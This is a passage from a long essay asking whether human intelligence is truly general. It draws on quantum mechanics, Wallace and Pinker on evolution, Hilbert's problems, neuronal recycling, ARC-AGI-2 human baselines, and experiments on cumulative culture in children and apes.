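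Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, measured the same quantity by suspending a single electron in a magnetic field and cooling it to its lowest energy states. They did not compare their result with earlier measurements or predictions until they had finished. They got 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. Theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion. Dawkins mentions Feynman's comparison of the theory's accuracy to knowing the width of North America to within a hair's breadth. On that scale, one part in a trillion is about five thousandths of a millimetre, much less than the width of a hair.

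The agreement would be an even stricter test if physicists knew α more precisely. The theory doesn't supply its value, so they have to measure it. The two best measurements, one with caesium atoms and one with rubidium, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) notes that switching from caesium to rubidium reversed the sign of the gap between theory and experiment. Fan and colleagues estimate that resolving the disagreement could make the test ten times stricter. For now, the comparison is limited by laboratory measurement rather than by anyone's ability to follow the theory.

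Whether physicists can explain their results depends on what counts as an explanation. If deriving a result from a general rule is enough, they can explain both the electron's magnetism and the 85.4 per cent win rate in the CHSH game. The rule of adding amplitudes and squaring the total accounts for both the two-hole experiment and the CHSH game. If an explanation must also include what happens between the source and the detector, physicists have several that contradict one another.

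Visualising is harder still. You can draw the wave for one electron, but the wave for two entangled electrons depends on six coordinates, three for each, so it isn't a wave in ordinary space. Nobody can picture a six-dimensional wave, though people easily work with six variables in spreadsheets.

Practice might help. Haldane pointed out that map-reading is an extraordinarily difficult mental trick that every educated person learns. Kent, in a study of the writer Mary Butts and popular science, quotes Haldane's description of imagining himself inside a curved space, where he stood on a transparent plane, looked up and saw its other side, and through it the soles of his own boots. Dawkins wonders whether children could acquire an intuition for quantum theory by growing up with computer games that follow its rules, but says he doesn't know.

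Testing a child who had played thousands of rounds of the CHSH game would be a good test of the Middle World explanation. The child would probably not be surprised when entangled players won 85 per cent of the time. But people aren't surprised when a dropped cup falls either, and for most of history nobody could explain it well. Familiarity might remove Feynman's "psychological" difficulty but leave the question about machinery unanswered.

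### Why do physicists still disagree?

In 2025, *Nature* surveyed physicists about what the equations of quantum mechanics mean, a century after they first appeared. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints its report. *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people attending a centenary meeting. It got 1,101 responses, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025). The response rate was roughly 7 per cent, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented, and the exact share who chose each answer matters less than how widely the answers varied.

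The table gives the most popular interpretations, with a rough account of how each treats the CHSH game.

| Interpretation | Share | What happens when Alice and Bob win |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | The photons had no definite answers until someone measured them, and physics gives only the odds |
| Epistemic | 17% | The quantum state describes what someone knows, so a result changes their expectations and nothing in the other room |
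| Many worlds | 15% | Both answers occur in each room, in different branches of the universe |
| Bohmian | 7% | The particles follow definite paths, and a shared wave lets a measurement in one room affect the other at once |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The shared wave is real, and when it collapses in one room the odds change in the other |
| Relational | 4% | Each result is a fact only in relation to some other system, such as Alice |

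Respondents also disagreed about the experiment with two holes. Asked about an unobserved electron, 31 per cent said it goes through both holes, 14 per cent said it doesn't, and 48 per cent called the question meaningless. The disagreement isn't new. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll of 33 people at a 2011 conference whose opinions "diverged wildly". CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks *Nature*'s results down by career stage and shows a range of views at every stage, so the disagreement isn't between generations.

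One possible reason is that human minds can't grasp the right answer. But if the answer were completely beyond us, we might expect physicists to have no intelligible candidates, and they have at least six. The candidates are strange, but people can state them, teach them and argue about their drawbacks. All of them may still be wrong, and the right one may be something no human would ever think of.

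Another possible reason is that no experiment has settled the matter. The interpretations broadly predict the same results, so we can't use the data to choose between them. A much cleverer species would have the same problem. Even Solomonoff induction, which assumes unlimited computing power, would rank two theories by simplicity alone if they predicted exactly the same observations.

Experiments have broken this kind of deadlock before. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics leaves out facts about particles, and for decades the dispute looked purely philosophical. Bell then showed that one version of Einstein's view, in which particles have definite properties and nothing distant can affect them, makes different predictions from quantum mechanics. Experiments contradicted that version. Some current interpretations may also be testable. Spontaneous collapse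 theories change the equations slightly. In 2025 physicists measured how fast particles tunnel through barriers and argued that the results don't fit Bohm's theory. In *Nature*'s survey, 58 per cent of respondents expected experiments to help decide between viable approaches.

The theory may also be unfinished. Quantum mechanics doesn't describe gravity, and three quarters of respondents expected a more complete theory to replace it, though most thought parts of it would survive. If they are right, physicists may be arguing about the meaning of a theory that is only approximately true.

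The lack of experiments that settle the question seems to me the best supported of these explanations, because without them we would expect people to disagree whatever their limits.

It doesn't rule out a cognitive limit as well, but such a limit would look more likely if physicists had a complete theory and no experiments left to do, and still couldn't make sense of the theory.

The survey also fits poorly with LeCun's suggestion that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it only adequate or useful in some circumstances. Like Halford's participants with five-way interactions, most of these physicists seem to know that they are missing something.

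### Which side does the example support?

People who think the mind is specialised are right that humans have no natural intuition for quantum mechanics. Our expectations about objects fit the world we evolved in and fail outside it, even for experts. But this shows only that our intuitions are specialised, not that our thinking is. Bell used ordinary reasoning to work out exactly where common sense and quantum mechanics differ, and anyone can check the 75 per cent limit in a few minutes. We can locate this blind spot despite lacking the intuition, much as Mariotte located the one in the eye without being able to see it.

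People can state, test and use quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive, though they still dispute what it describes.

The people who discovered quantum mechanics had brains adapted to the same world of medium-sized objects as everyone else's, and none of their ancestors gained anything by predicting the behaviour of an electron. Their success is good evidence that human thought can reach far beyond the problems that shaped it. But they relied on decades of puzzling measurements, such as the colours of light that hot gases give off, to learn that the older physics was wrong, and much of the mathematics they needed already existed. We also can't infer from one success how many equally important theories nobody has thought of.

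## What do humanity's achievements show about the mind?

People have mastered quantum mechanics and many other subjects that can't have helped their distant ancestors to survive. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace argued that natural selection could not explain such abilities. The conclusion was awkward for him because he had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin.

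Wallace argued from the principle that natural selection makes an animal only slightly better than its competitors and never produces an organ for future use. Comparing skulls, he put the average brain size of "savages" at 26 and that of "civilised" people at 32, on a scale where the average great ape's was 10. He thought that a good mathematician surpassed someone who counts only to three or five by more than a thousand to one, although their brains might differ in size only as six to five. Since hunters had no use for geometry or the idea of infinity, he reasoned, natural selection should have given them "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", but they had one almost as good as a philosopher's. He inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse.

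His ranking of peoples came from the race science of his day, but the puzzle doesn't depend on it. Children from foraging communities can learn algebra at school, even though their ancestors had no algebra for natural selection to act on.

*Man and Natural Selection*, an 1871 reply to Wallace, points out that people train animals to do things they never do in the wild, so humans aren't the only species with unused abilities. This weakens the case for a guiding intelligence, but it doesn't explain why humans have so much more unused ability than other animals. A horse can learn dressage but not geometry. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), claims that biologists have made no progress on the puzzle in more than 165 years. That is too pessimistic, because psychologists have at least proposed a detailed answer.

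### Pinker's answer to Wallace

Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that foraging takes far more thought than Wallace believed. Animals protect themselves with speed or armour, and plants with poisons. People get round these defences with traps, weapons and cooking. They can improve these methods within a lifetime, while the animals and plants need many generations to evolve a response. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of living the cognitive niche.

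Pinker disputes Wallace's claim that foragers showed no more ingenuity in hunting than jaguars or wolves do. He cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around it, filled it with smoke, and blocked the other exits where smoke escaped. They dug several holes but missed the armadillo. Then one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He laid the vine along the ground to show how far and in which direction the tunnel ran, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

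Hunting also takes a long time to learn. In the foraging societies that Pinker cites, men don't produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Language makes this learning easier. Someone who teaches you to fish still knows how to fish, so people can trade knowledge without losing it, and they gain more from cooperating.

This explains why natural selection would favour clever hunters, but Wallace could still ask how a hunter's mind can do mathematics. Pinker's second suggestion is that people extend old ideas by metaphor and then combine them. In English, a messenger can go to Istanbul, an inheritance can go to Fred and a traffic light can go from green to red. The metaphor is useful because some of the logic of movement still applies. A messenger who has gone from Paris to Istanbul is no longer in Paris, and a house that has gone from Michael to Lisa no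 longer belongs to Michael. Ideas about pushing can likewise become ideas about causes, since in both cases you can ask what would have happened otherwise. Once people can think about a quantity that changes and a cause that changes it, they have the basic ideas needed for a scientific law.

People can then think about many more things by combining words. With about ten words to choose from at each position, a speaker can build $10^{20}$ different 20-word sentences, most of them new.

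Pinker offers some evidence that these metaphors are more than old figures of speech. Children make mistakes they can't have copied from adults, such as asking for reading "behind the dinner", which treats time as space. In experiments, a simple spatial task interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. His genetic evidence is weaker than it was in 2010. He predicted that genes affecting intelligence, language or social life would show traces of natural selection, and cited FOXP2, a gene that affects speech and grammar. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and her colleagues examined a more diverse set of human genomes and found no sign of the recent selection on FOXP2 that earlier work had reported.

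Pinker doesn't think abstract thought comes easily to anyone. He says that people in most times and places have counted exactly only up to two, and that their untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval physics. Yet some people invented modern science, and everyone can learn it. On his account, people therefore have a general ability built out of specialised parts.

Such an ability might fail on a subject that resembles nothing people already know. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suspected that humans can learn very different skills only when a subject maps easily onto an inborn way of thinking. Quantum mechanics suggests that even a slight match can be enough. No familiar picture fits an electron, but for many purposes physicists can work with it by manipulating symbols according to rules.

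### Thousands of tasks at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in GreaterWrong's entry, compares whole species.

1. Humans learn thousands of very different tasks better than other primates do.
2. Evolution did not give humans a separate instinct for each of these tasks.
3. The best explanation is that the tasks share deeper subproblems, which human brains handle better. **(Disputed)**
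4. Therefore humans have an ability that works across a very wide range of domains.

Humans have landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and chimpanzees have done neither. This difference is striking because the two tasks seem to have so little in common. Dexterity could explain why people are better at several crafts, but it doesn't help much with number theory.

Yudkowsky thinks we underestimate how much tasks have in common. Someone who knew nothing about the brain would see that ships differ from anvils but miss the mental work that sailors and smiths share. Neuroscientists have already found some of this shared work. He expects them to find more, so he says we should already assume more overlap than we can see.

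This last step is weak, because research can also uncover hidden differences. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, some experts expected that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best humans at Go, but a specialised program did it. A brain may use the same faculty for two tasks that could be done with different ones.

The third premise also limits how much the length of the list can show. Suppose there are only 20 subproblems and each trade uses five of them. Then the number of trades with different requirements is

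$$\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$$

A mind that was good at 20 things could enter all of these trades and look almost unlimited. The more the tasks rely on the same abilities, the fewer separate tests they provide. Humanity's many trades are good evidence that people have some widely useful ability, but much weaker evidence about how many kinds of problem it covers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that general intelligence is a single unified capacity, could still accept that people practise a wide range of trades.

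Yudkowsky himself doesn't claim that people are perfectly general. He thinks people program so badly partly because they have to represent code with parts of the brain that evolved for seeing and hearing.

LeCun argued that chess proves human limits because people can't remember enough branching lines of play to search them properly. According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people "could have invented chess in the first place", along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

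Inventing a domain is a different achievement from doing well in it, and chess programs play very well but didn't invent chess. However, people tend to invent games that people can play, so chess was always likely to suit us. A game that required players to hold 20 items in working memory would never have become popular. The 747 is a better example of general intelligence, because nobody designed the behaviour of air to suit human minds, and engineers had to learn how wings work to make the aeroplane fly.

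### Does the list leave out our failures?

People compile the list of human achievements, so they naturally include what people have managed to do. A list of important problems compiled by chimpanzees might also favour chimpanzees. We can reduce this bias by looking at problems that people wrote down before anyone knew the answers.

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems for the coming century. Mathematicians disagree about how to classify some of them, but one common count, as of the mid-2020s, goes like this.

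| Status | Count | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 9 | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | Can you always cut up a flat-sided solid and rebuild it as another of equal volume? (No) |
| Partly solved, or solved on some readings | 9 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 | Put physics on exact axioms |
| Open | 3 | 8, 13, 16 | The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out |
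| Too vague to settle | 2 | 4, 23 | Develop the calculus of variations further |

If we leave out the two vague problems, mathematicians have fully solved nine of 21 (43 per cent) and made substantial progress on 18 (86 per cent). This is an impressive record for questions that nobody had been able to answer by 1900.

Some of the answers to Hilbert's problems are proofs that nobody can do what he wanted. His tenth problem asked for a procedure to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The first problem asked for a proof of a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove or refute it from the usual axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians still argue over whether that counts as a solution. In both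 cases people discovered a limit that does not come from the human brain and would apply to any mind that worked from the same axioms or followed a program.

Hilbert's list avoids the bias of hindsight, but a human still chose the problems. He said that a good problem should be difficult but not completely inaccessible, so he was trying to choose problems that people could solve. He also couldn't include a question that no human would think of. Armstrong complained in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that people do well when problems come in "easy to understand formats". Mathematicians spend much of their time putting problems into such formats.

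A list that no human selected would be a harder test, and at least one exists. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished proving, for every Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols, whether it ever stops when it starts on a blank tape. There are nearly 17 trillion of these machines, counting duplicates, and the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Computers checked almost all of the machines, but people had to invent the methods and work through a few difficult cases individually.

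Armstrong expected people to be hopeless at predicting complicated random machines. The group's success suggests that people with computers can get further than he implied, though only with very small machines. With a sixth state, the behaviour of some machines depends on questions like the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one. These machines mark a limit of human methods, but other minds might find them just as hard, so we can't conclude that a better mind would do much better.

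### New skills in old brain circuits

The argument from achievement assumes that people had no specific skill for the things they went on to master. But perhaps skills specialised for other tasks happened to be useful for these things too.

Writing is only about five thousand years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have built a brain area for reading. Yet literate adults recognise words with a small patch of the visual system that lies in nearly the same place in everyone. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this with his theory of neuronal recycling, in which a new cultural skill takes over a circuit that evolved for a similar purpose, and that circuit affects how easily people learn the skill.

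In Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word*, Dehaene describes early scans of people who can't read, in whom this region responds most to pictures of objects and faces. It is also sensitive to small shapes, such as the Y where a branch divides. He suspects that people settled on letters with shapes that the brain already recognised easily. The old circuit can also make reading harder, because the visual system treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing. This helps people recognise a cup from either side but leads children to confuse b with d.

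In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2017) extended the idea to advanced mathematics, which he thinks recycles brain areas for time, number and space. He added that, according to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, language joins these systems and takes them beyond their original limits.

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, looked for such recycling by scanning 15 professional mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences. Participants heard short statements, thought about each one for four seconds and then judged it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge, such as what happened to debtors in ancient Greece.

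The mathematicians correctly judged 63 per cent of the mathematical statements and 65 per cent of the general ones, so the two kinds were about equally hard for them. The comparison group correctly judged 64 per cent of the general statements but only 37 per cent of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated the same network of areas towards the front, top and lower sides of the brain. These areas barely overlapped with those for language and general knowledge, but they did overlap with areas that respond to numbers and formulas in non-mathematicians. The mathematicians also had weaker responses to faces in a nearby area, as we might expect if some of the space had come to be used for mathematics.

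These results fit the recycling theory, but they don't show which came first. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper for the journal, pointed out in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that becoming a mathematician might change how someone does arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to beginners and scanning their brains as they learn. The low activity in language areas is also compatible with the views of Spelke and Pinker, since, as Amalric and Dehaene allow, experts may have needed words to learn ideas that they no longer think about in words.

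It's also unclear how specialised the recycled areas were originally. The mathematicians' network overlaps with what neuroscientists call the multiple-demand system, a set of areas active in many kinds of demanding task. Amalric and Dehaene found the same network when they compared easy mathematics with hard general knowledge, so difficulty alone didn't explain their results. But an area that responds to easy mathematics can still do other work. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023) reports that areas for calculation also respond to the complexity of patterns of just two sounds, which contain no geometry. Perhaps these areas process many kinds of abstract structure, of which number is only the most familiar.

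Blind mathematicians provide further evidence of the mind's flexibility. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) found that blind mathematicians use much the same brain network as sighted ones, with extra activity in areas that normally handle vision.

So the recycling theory describes how people learn new things, which is compatible with the claim that they can. If a circuit that once helped an ape judge distances can now help a topologist with spaces nobody has seen, we can infer little about what it can do from its origin. The theory does give us a reason to expect gaps in what people can learn. People should do best in subjects that resemble something an old circuit handles, and they might find a subject with no such resemblance very hard or never think of it. We can't infer how common those subjects are from a list of successes.

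### Would specialists do better?

Armstrong worried that a mind might have to give up too much to be broad. His made-up model multiplies a mind's social, spatial and scientific scores to get its power. The lopsided mind, with scores of 100, 5 and 5, came out ahead with a power of 2,500.

Specialists could work together to make up for each other's weaknesses, but Armstrong supposes that such different minds are hard to connect. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) pooled their strengths perfectly, they would form a mind of (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. In his example, the pair manages only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone.

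Human specialists seem to have this problem far less. An engineer and a diplomat can work together because, before they specialised, they already shared a language and a large stock of ordinary knowledge. If connecting specialists is the hard part, as Armstrong supposes, then some general ability in each of them is worth much more than his multiplication suggests.

The computer engineer Wei Dai had reminded Armstrong how many trades people can enter. He also asked why evolution hadn't already produced species to do jobs such as chemical engineering, if specialised minds were the better way to do them. Armstrong answered that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that human intelligence may have grown mainly through competition between humans.

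Wei Dai's question is easy to answer for chemical engineering, because there were no chemical plants for a species to adapt to. But the answer also shows the advantage of a general mind, since an apprentice can learn a trade in a few years, while a trade that lasts a century gives natural selection only about four human generations to act. Specialists can do better in an environment that stays the same for long enough, as bees do with their hives, but an animal that can learn new trades will adapt faster to one that keeps changing.

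This supports Wei Dai against the suggestion that the disadvantages of breadth are too great, at least for the trades people actually enter. It doesn't show how much of an apprentice's skill comes from her own mind, since she learns from people who already know the trade, and she probably would not have invented it herself.

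## Does the generality belong to individuals or to their culture?

The argument from achievement can go wrong when it moves from what humanity has done to what one person could do. Write L(h, d) for "human h could learn domain d, given some years and a teacher". Then

$$\forall d\,\exists h\; L(h,d) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists h\,\forall d\; L(h,d)$$

Even if every domain has someone who could learn it, there may be no one who could learn every domain. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people, and music and medicine are the only domains. If Ann can learn only music and Ben can learn only medicine, each domain has someone who could learn it, but neither person could learn both. A species of extreme specialists could have built everything we have built, as long as it had enough kinds of specialists and they could cooperate.

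Descartes thought everyone had reason, which he called a universal instrument. This is a stronger claim than the case from civilisation makes, but the spread of literacy gives it some support. By common estimates, the share of adults who can read has risen from about one in eight in 1820 to about seven in eight now, so most of those who couldn't read evidently lacked schooling rather than ability. But reading is only one domain, and nobody has tried to teach everyone a subject like topology.

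### What does a panel's perfect score mean?

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from 2025, shows how far apart individual and group scores can be. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, reported that the average test-taker scored 60 per cent, while a "panel" of at least two people scored 100 per cent.

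The way the designers selected the puzzles guaranteed the panel a perfect score. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 members of the public made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, and that 62 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The designers then kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within two tries. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, points out that more than 300 candidates did not meet this standard. Its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 puzzles in the set used to rank AI systems, and puts the average person's score on that set at 53 per cent or lower.

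A panel can also look much better than its members when the members are all alike. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each has a 60 per cent chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^9 - 9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^8 \approx 0.996$$

so the panel would solve nearly every puzzle. One of these people would solve all 120 with probability $0.6^{120}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-27}$. Nobody in this example is a specialist. The gap comes entirely from ordinary lapses that other people happen not to share.

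Puzzles from the first version of the test show a similar gap without the selection. In *H-ARC* (2024), the average person solved 64.2 per cent of the puzzles in one set within three attempts, while 98.8 per cent were solved by at least one person. But two people who tried a hidden set of 100 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, so some individuals can do almost as well as a panel.

These scores measure what people work out in a couple of minutes, not what they could learn. In the 2025 study, ARC Prize paid participants five dollars for each puzzle they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had reason to skip the hard ones. Someone who missed a rule might well have understood it once another person explained it, as most people do with Wason's cards.

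### Intelligence outside the head

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem, but he also gave a more interesting reason to doubt that individuals are generally intelligent. As quoted in MIRI's reply, he wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". In his view, most human intelligence lies in books, tools, mathematics and science, and "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He added that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

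That last argument is weak. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so comparing people can't show how much the design matters. The smartest chimpanzee has little more power than other chimpanzees, but that doesn't show that a human brain would make no difference.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has better evidence for the cultural view. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later found the plant, ground it up and ate several pounds a day, but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they had probably missed the steps local people used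 to make it safe. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich argues that these capable, strongly motivated adults couldn't work out in weeks what a local child would have learned from her relatives. He calls a population whose members learn from one another a collective brain. Its techniques can build up over generations until they exceed what any one person could invent, a process called cumulative culture. Starving men with a few weeks to experiment are a poor test of what human reasoning can do, but the example does show that a European education had not made them competent in general.

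Henrich's other well-known case is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who wanted to save time might drop the other steps. She would notice nothing wrong, because the remaining poison takes years to cause harm. People stay healthy by copying the whole procedure, though they can't say what each step is for.

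*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post its author labels "free speculation", takes the cultural account further by suggesting that humans may have an inborn capacity for complex language that other animals lack, and may otherwise be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Language lets people exchange complicated ideas and build up knowledge, which could account for most of what humans have done. The author wouldn't be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. If this is right, the Moon landing is poor evidence of how intelligent an individual human is.

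One commenter replied that communication "takes place in the brain not the kidneys". If language is a mental ability, having it makes a species more intelligent, and a comparison of minds should include it. The post is still a useful warning against inferring a large difference between two species' brains from a large difference in what they build. A small difference in brains could lead to an enormous difference in what they build if only one of them can accumulate knowledge.

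Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call human intelligence "a collective property, not an individual one". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better brains. They also cite their own finding that AI models trained to reason produce objections and replies, as if several people were talking. They take this as a sign that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. But the finding could equally show that one mind can learn to do what a group does.

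### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

If culture accounts for the difference between humans and apes, very young children should be no better than apes at most things, but much better at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this with 16 kinds of task, which took each participant three to five hours. Some tasks were physical, such as following a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

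| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Age | 2.5 years | 3 to 21 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Correct on physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Overall, the children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world, and the chimpanzees were better at using a stick to get a reward. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills, which children use to learn everything else. That would be an odd specialisation, since being good at learning from other people greatly widens what a mind can do.

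The result doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees reason about objects equally well. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The tests would miss any ability that humans develop at five or fifteen. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because a human ran every test.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, looked directly for the accumulation of knowledge. They gave groups of animals and groups of children a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The animals received carrot, apple and grapes, and the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

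| | Number | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4 | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | about 20 | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied one another and gave away 215 stickers. The researchers saw no teaching and no gifts among the animals. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had mostly copied what they saw or had received a gift, and at least two of these were true of most of them. In another experiment, the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of four groups to solve the whole box, but the rest of her group learned little from her.

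Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for 20 minutes each and with no demonstration, and some of them reached the last stage. Children had seemed to succeed because they helped one another, but nobody had tested them alone. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage in 30 hours in a group. The comparison points to a difference between individual minds, although British four-year-olds have also had years of practice with buttons and dials.

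Other experiments narrow the difference in social learning between humans and chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues left two groups of chimpanzees with a puzzle box for three months, and none of the 66 animals solved it. They then taught one chimpanzee in each group to solve it, and 14 others learned from those two. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill from others that they failed to invent themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do.

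Chimpanzees seem less willing than children to switch to a better technique. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, few chimpanzees adopted a quicker technique they had watched while their old one still worked, though most did so once the old one became much slower. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, found that most of the 3- to 5-year-olds they tested did switch to a better method. However, of those who switched, 85 per cent later went back to the method they had learned first. The difference between the species in these experiments is real but smaller than the difference between their technologies, which fits the idea that cultural accumulation magnifies it.

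### Can people improve what they don't understand?

In the most radical version of the cultural account, people can improve a tool without understanding it. If copying whatever works is enough, the quality of a tool is not evidence that its makers reasoned well.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants tried to make it roll as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can put the heavier part where it gives the wheel a push at the start. The participants were in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which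 of two wheels would win.

In a second version, people could also pass on a written theory. This didn't improve the wheels or people's overall understanding. Many theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that factor and neglect the other.

François Osiurak and his colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment, but their participants' understanding improved along with the wheel. Osiurak argues that people improve tools through technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another, and that other people's inventions give them material to reason about. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) adds that participants in all these studies had learned basic physics at school and formed ideas about how the wheel worked, so they made their choices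 with partial understanding.

The number of possible arrangements makes this plausible. If each of the four weights has 12 positions, there are $12^4$, or 20,736, arrangements, and a chain of five people gets only 25 attempts. Random changes would find improvements slowly, but even a half-right idea, such as "move the weights inwards", would avoid most of the search. Derex's result is therefore good evidence that a technique can improve faster than people's understanding of it, but weaker evidence that people could do without understanding altogether.

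*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that understanding matters more when conditions change. A person who copies a technique without knowing why it works may not know how to adapt it. The Royal Navy, for example, had prevented scurvy with lemon juice since the 1790s, but nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed just as sour but contained much less of the vitamin. Steamships had shortened most voyages, so few people noticed the difference until members of polar expeditions began to fall ill. Some doctors then decided that the fruit had never been the cure and blamed tainted meat.

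### Group size and the Tasmanian toolkit

If a population is a collective brain, a larger population should hold more knowledge. Derex and colleagues (2013) tested this with 366 men who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. They then had 15 turns to make either one, and could look at how others in their group had done it. The larger groups forgot less, improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep making both.

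A big group has this advantage even if its members are no cleverer. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of remembering how to make the net. The chance that everyone forgets is $0.8^2$, or 64 per cent, in a group of two, and $0.8^{16}$, or about 3 per cent, in a group of sixteen. As long as one person remembers, the rest can learn from him.

Henrich (2004) had used a similar idea to explain a puzzle in Tasmanian archaeology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants used a much smaller range of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland did. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish with scales, but the islanders had stopped doing both by then.

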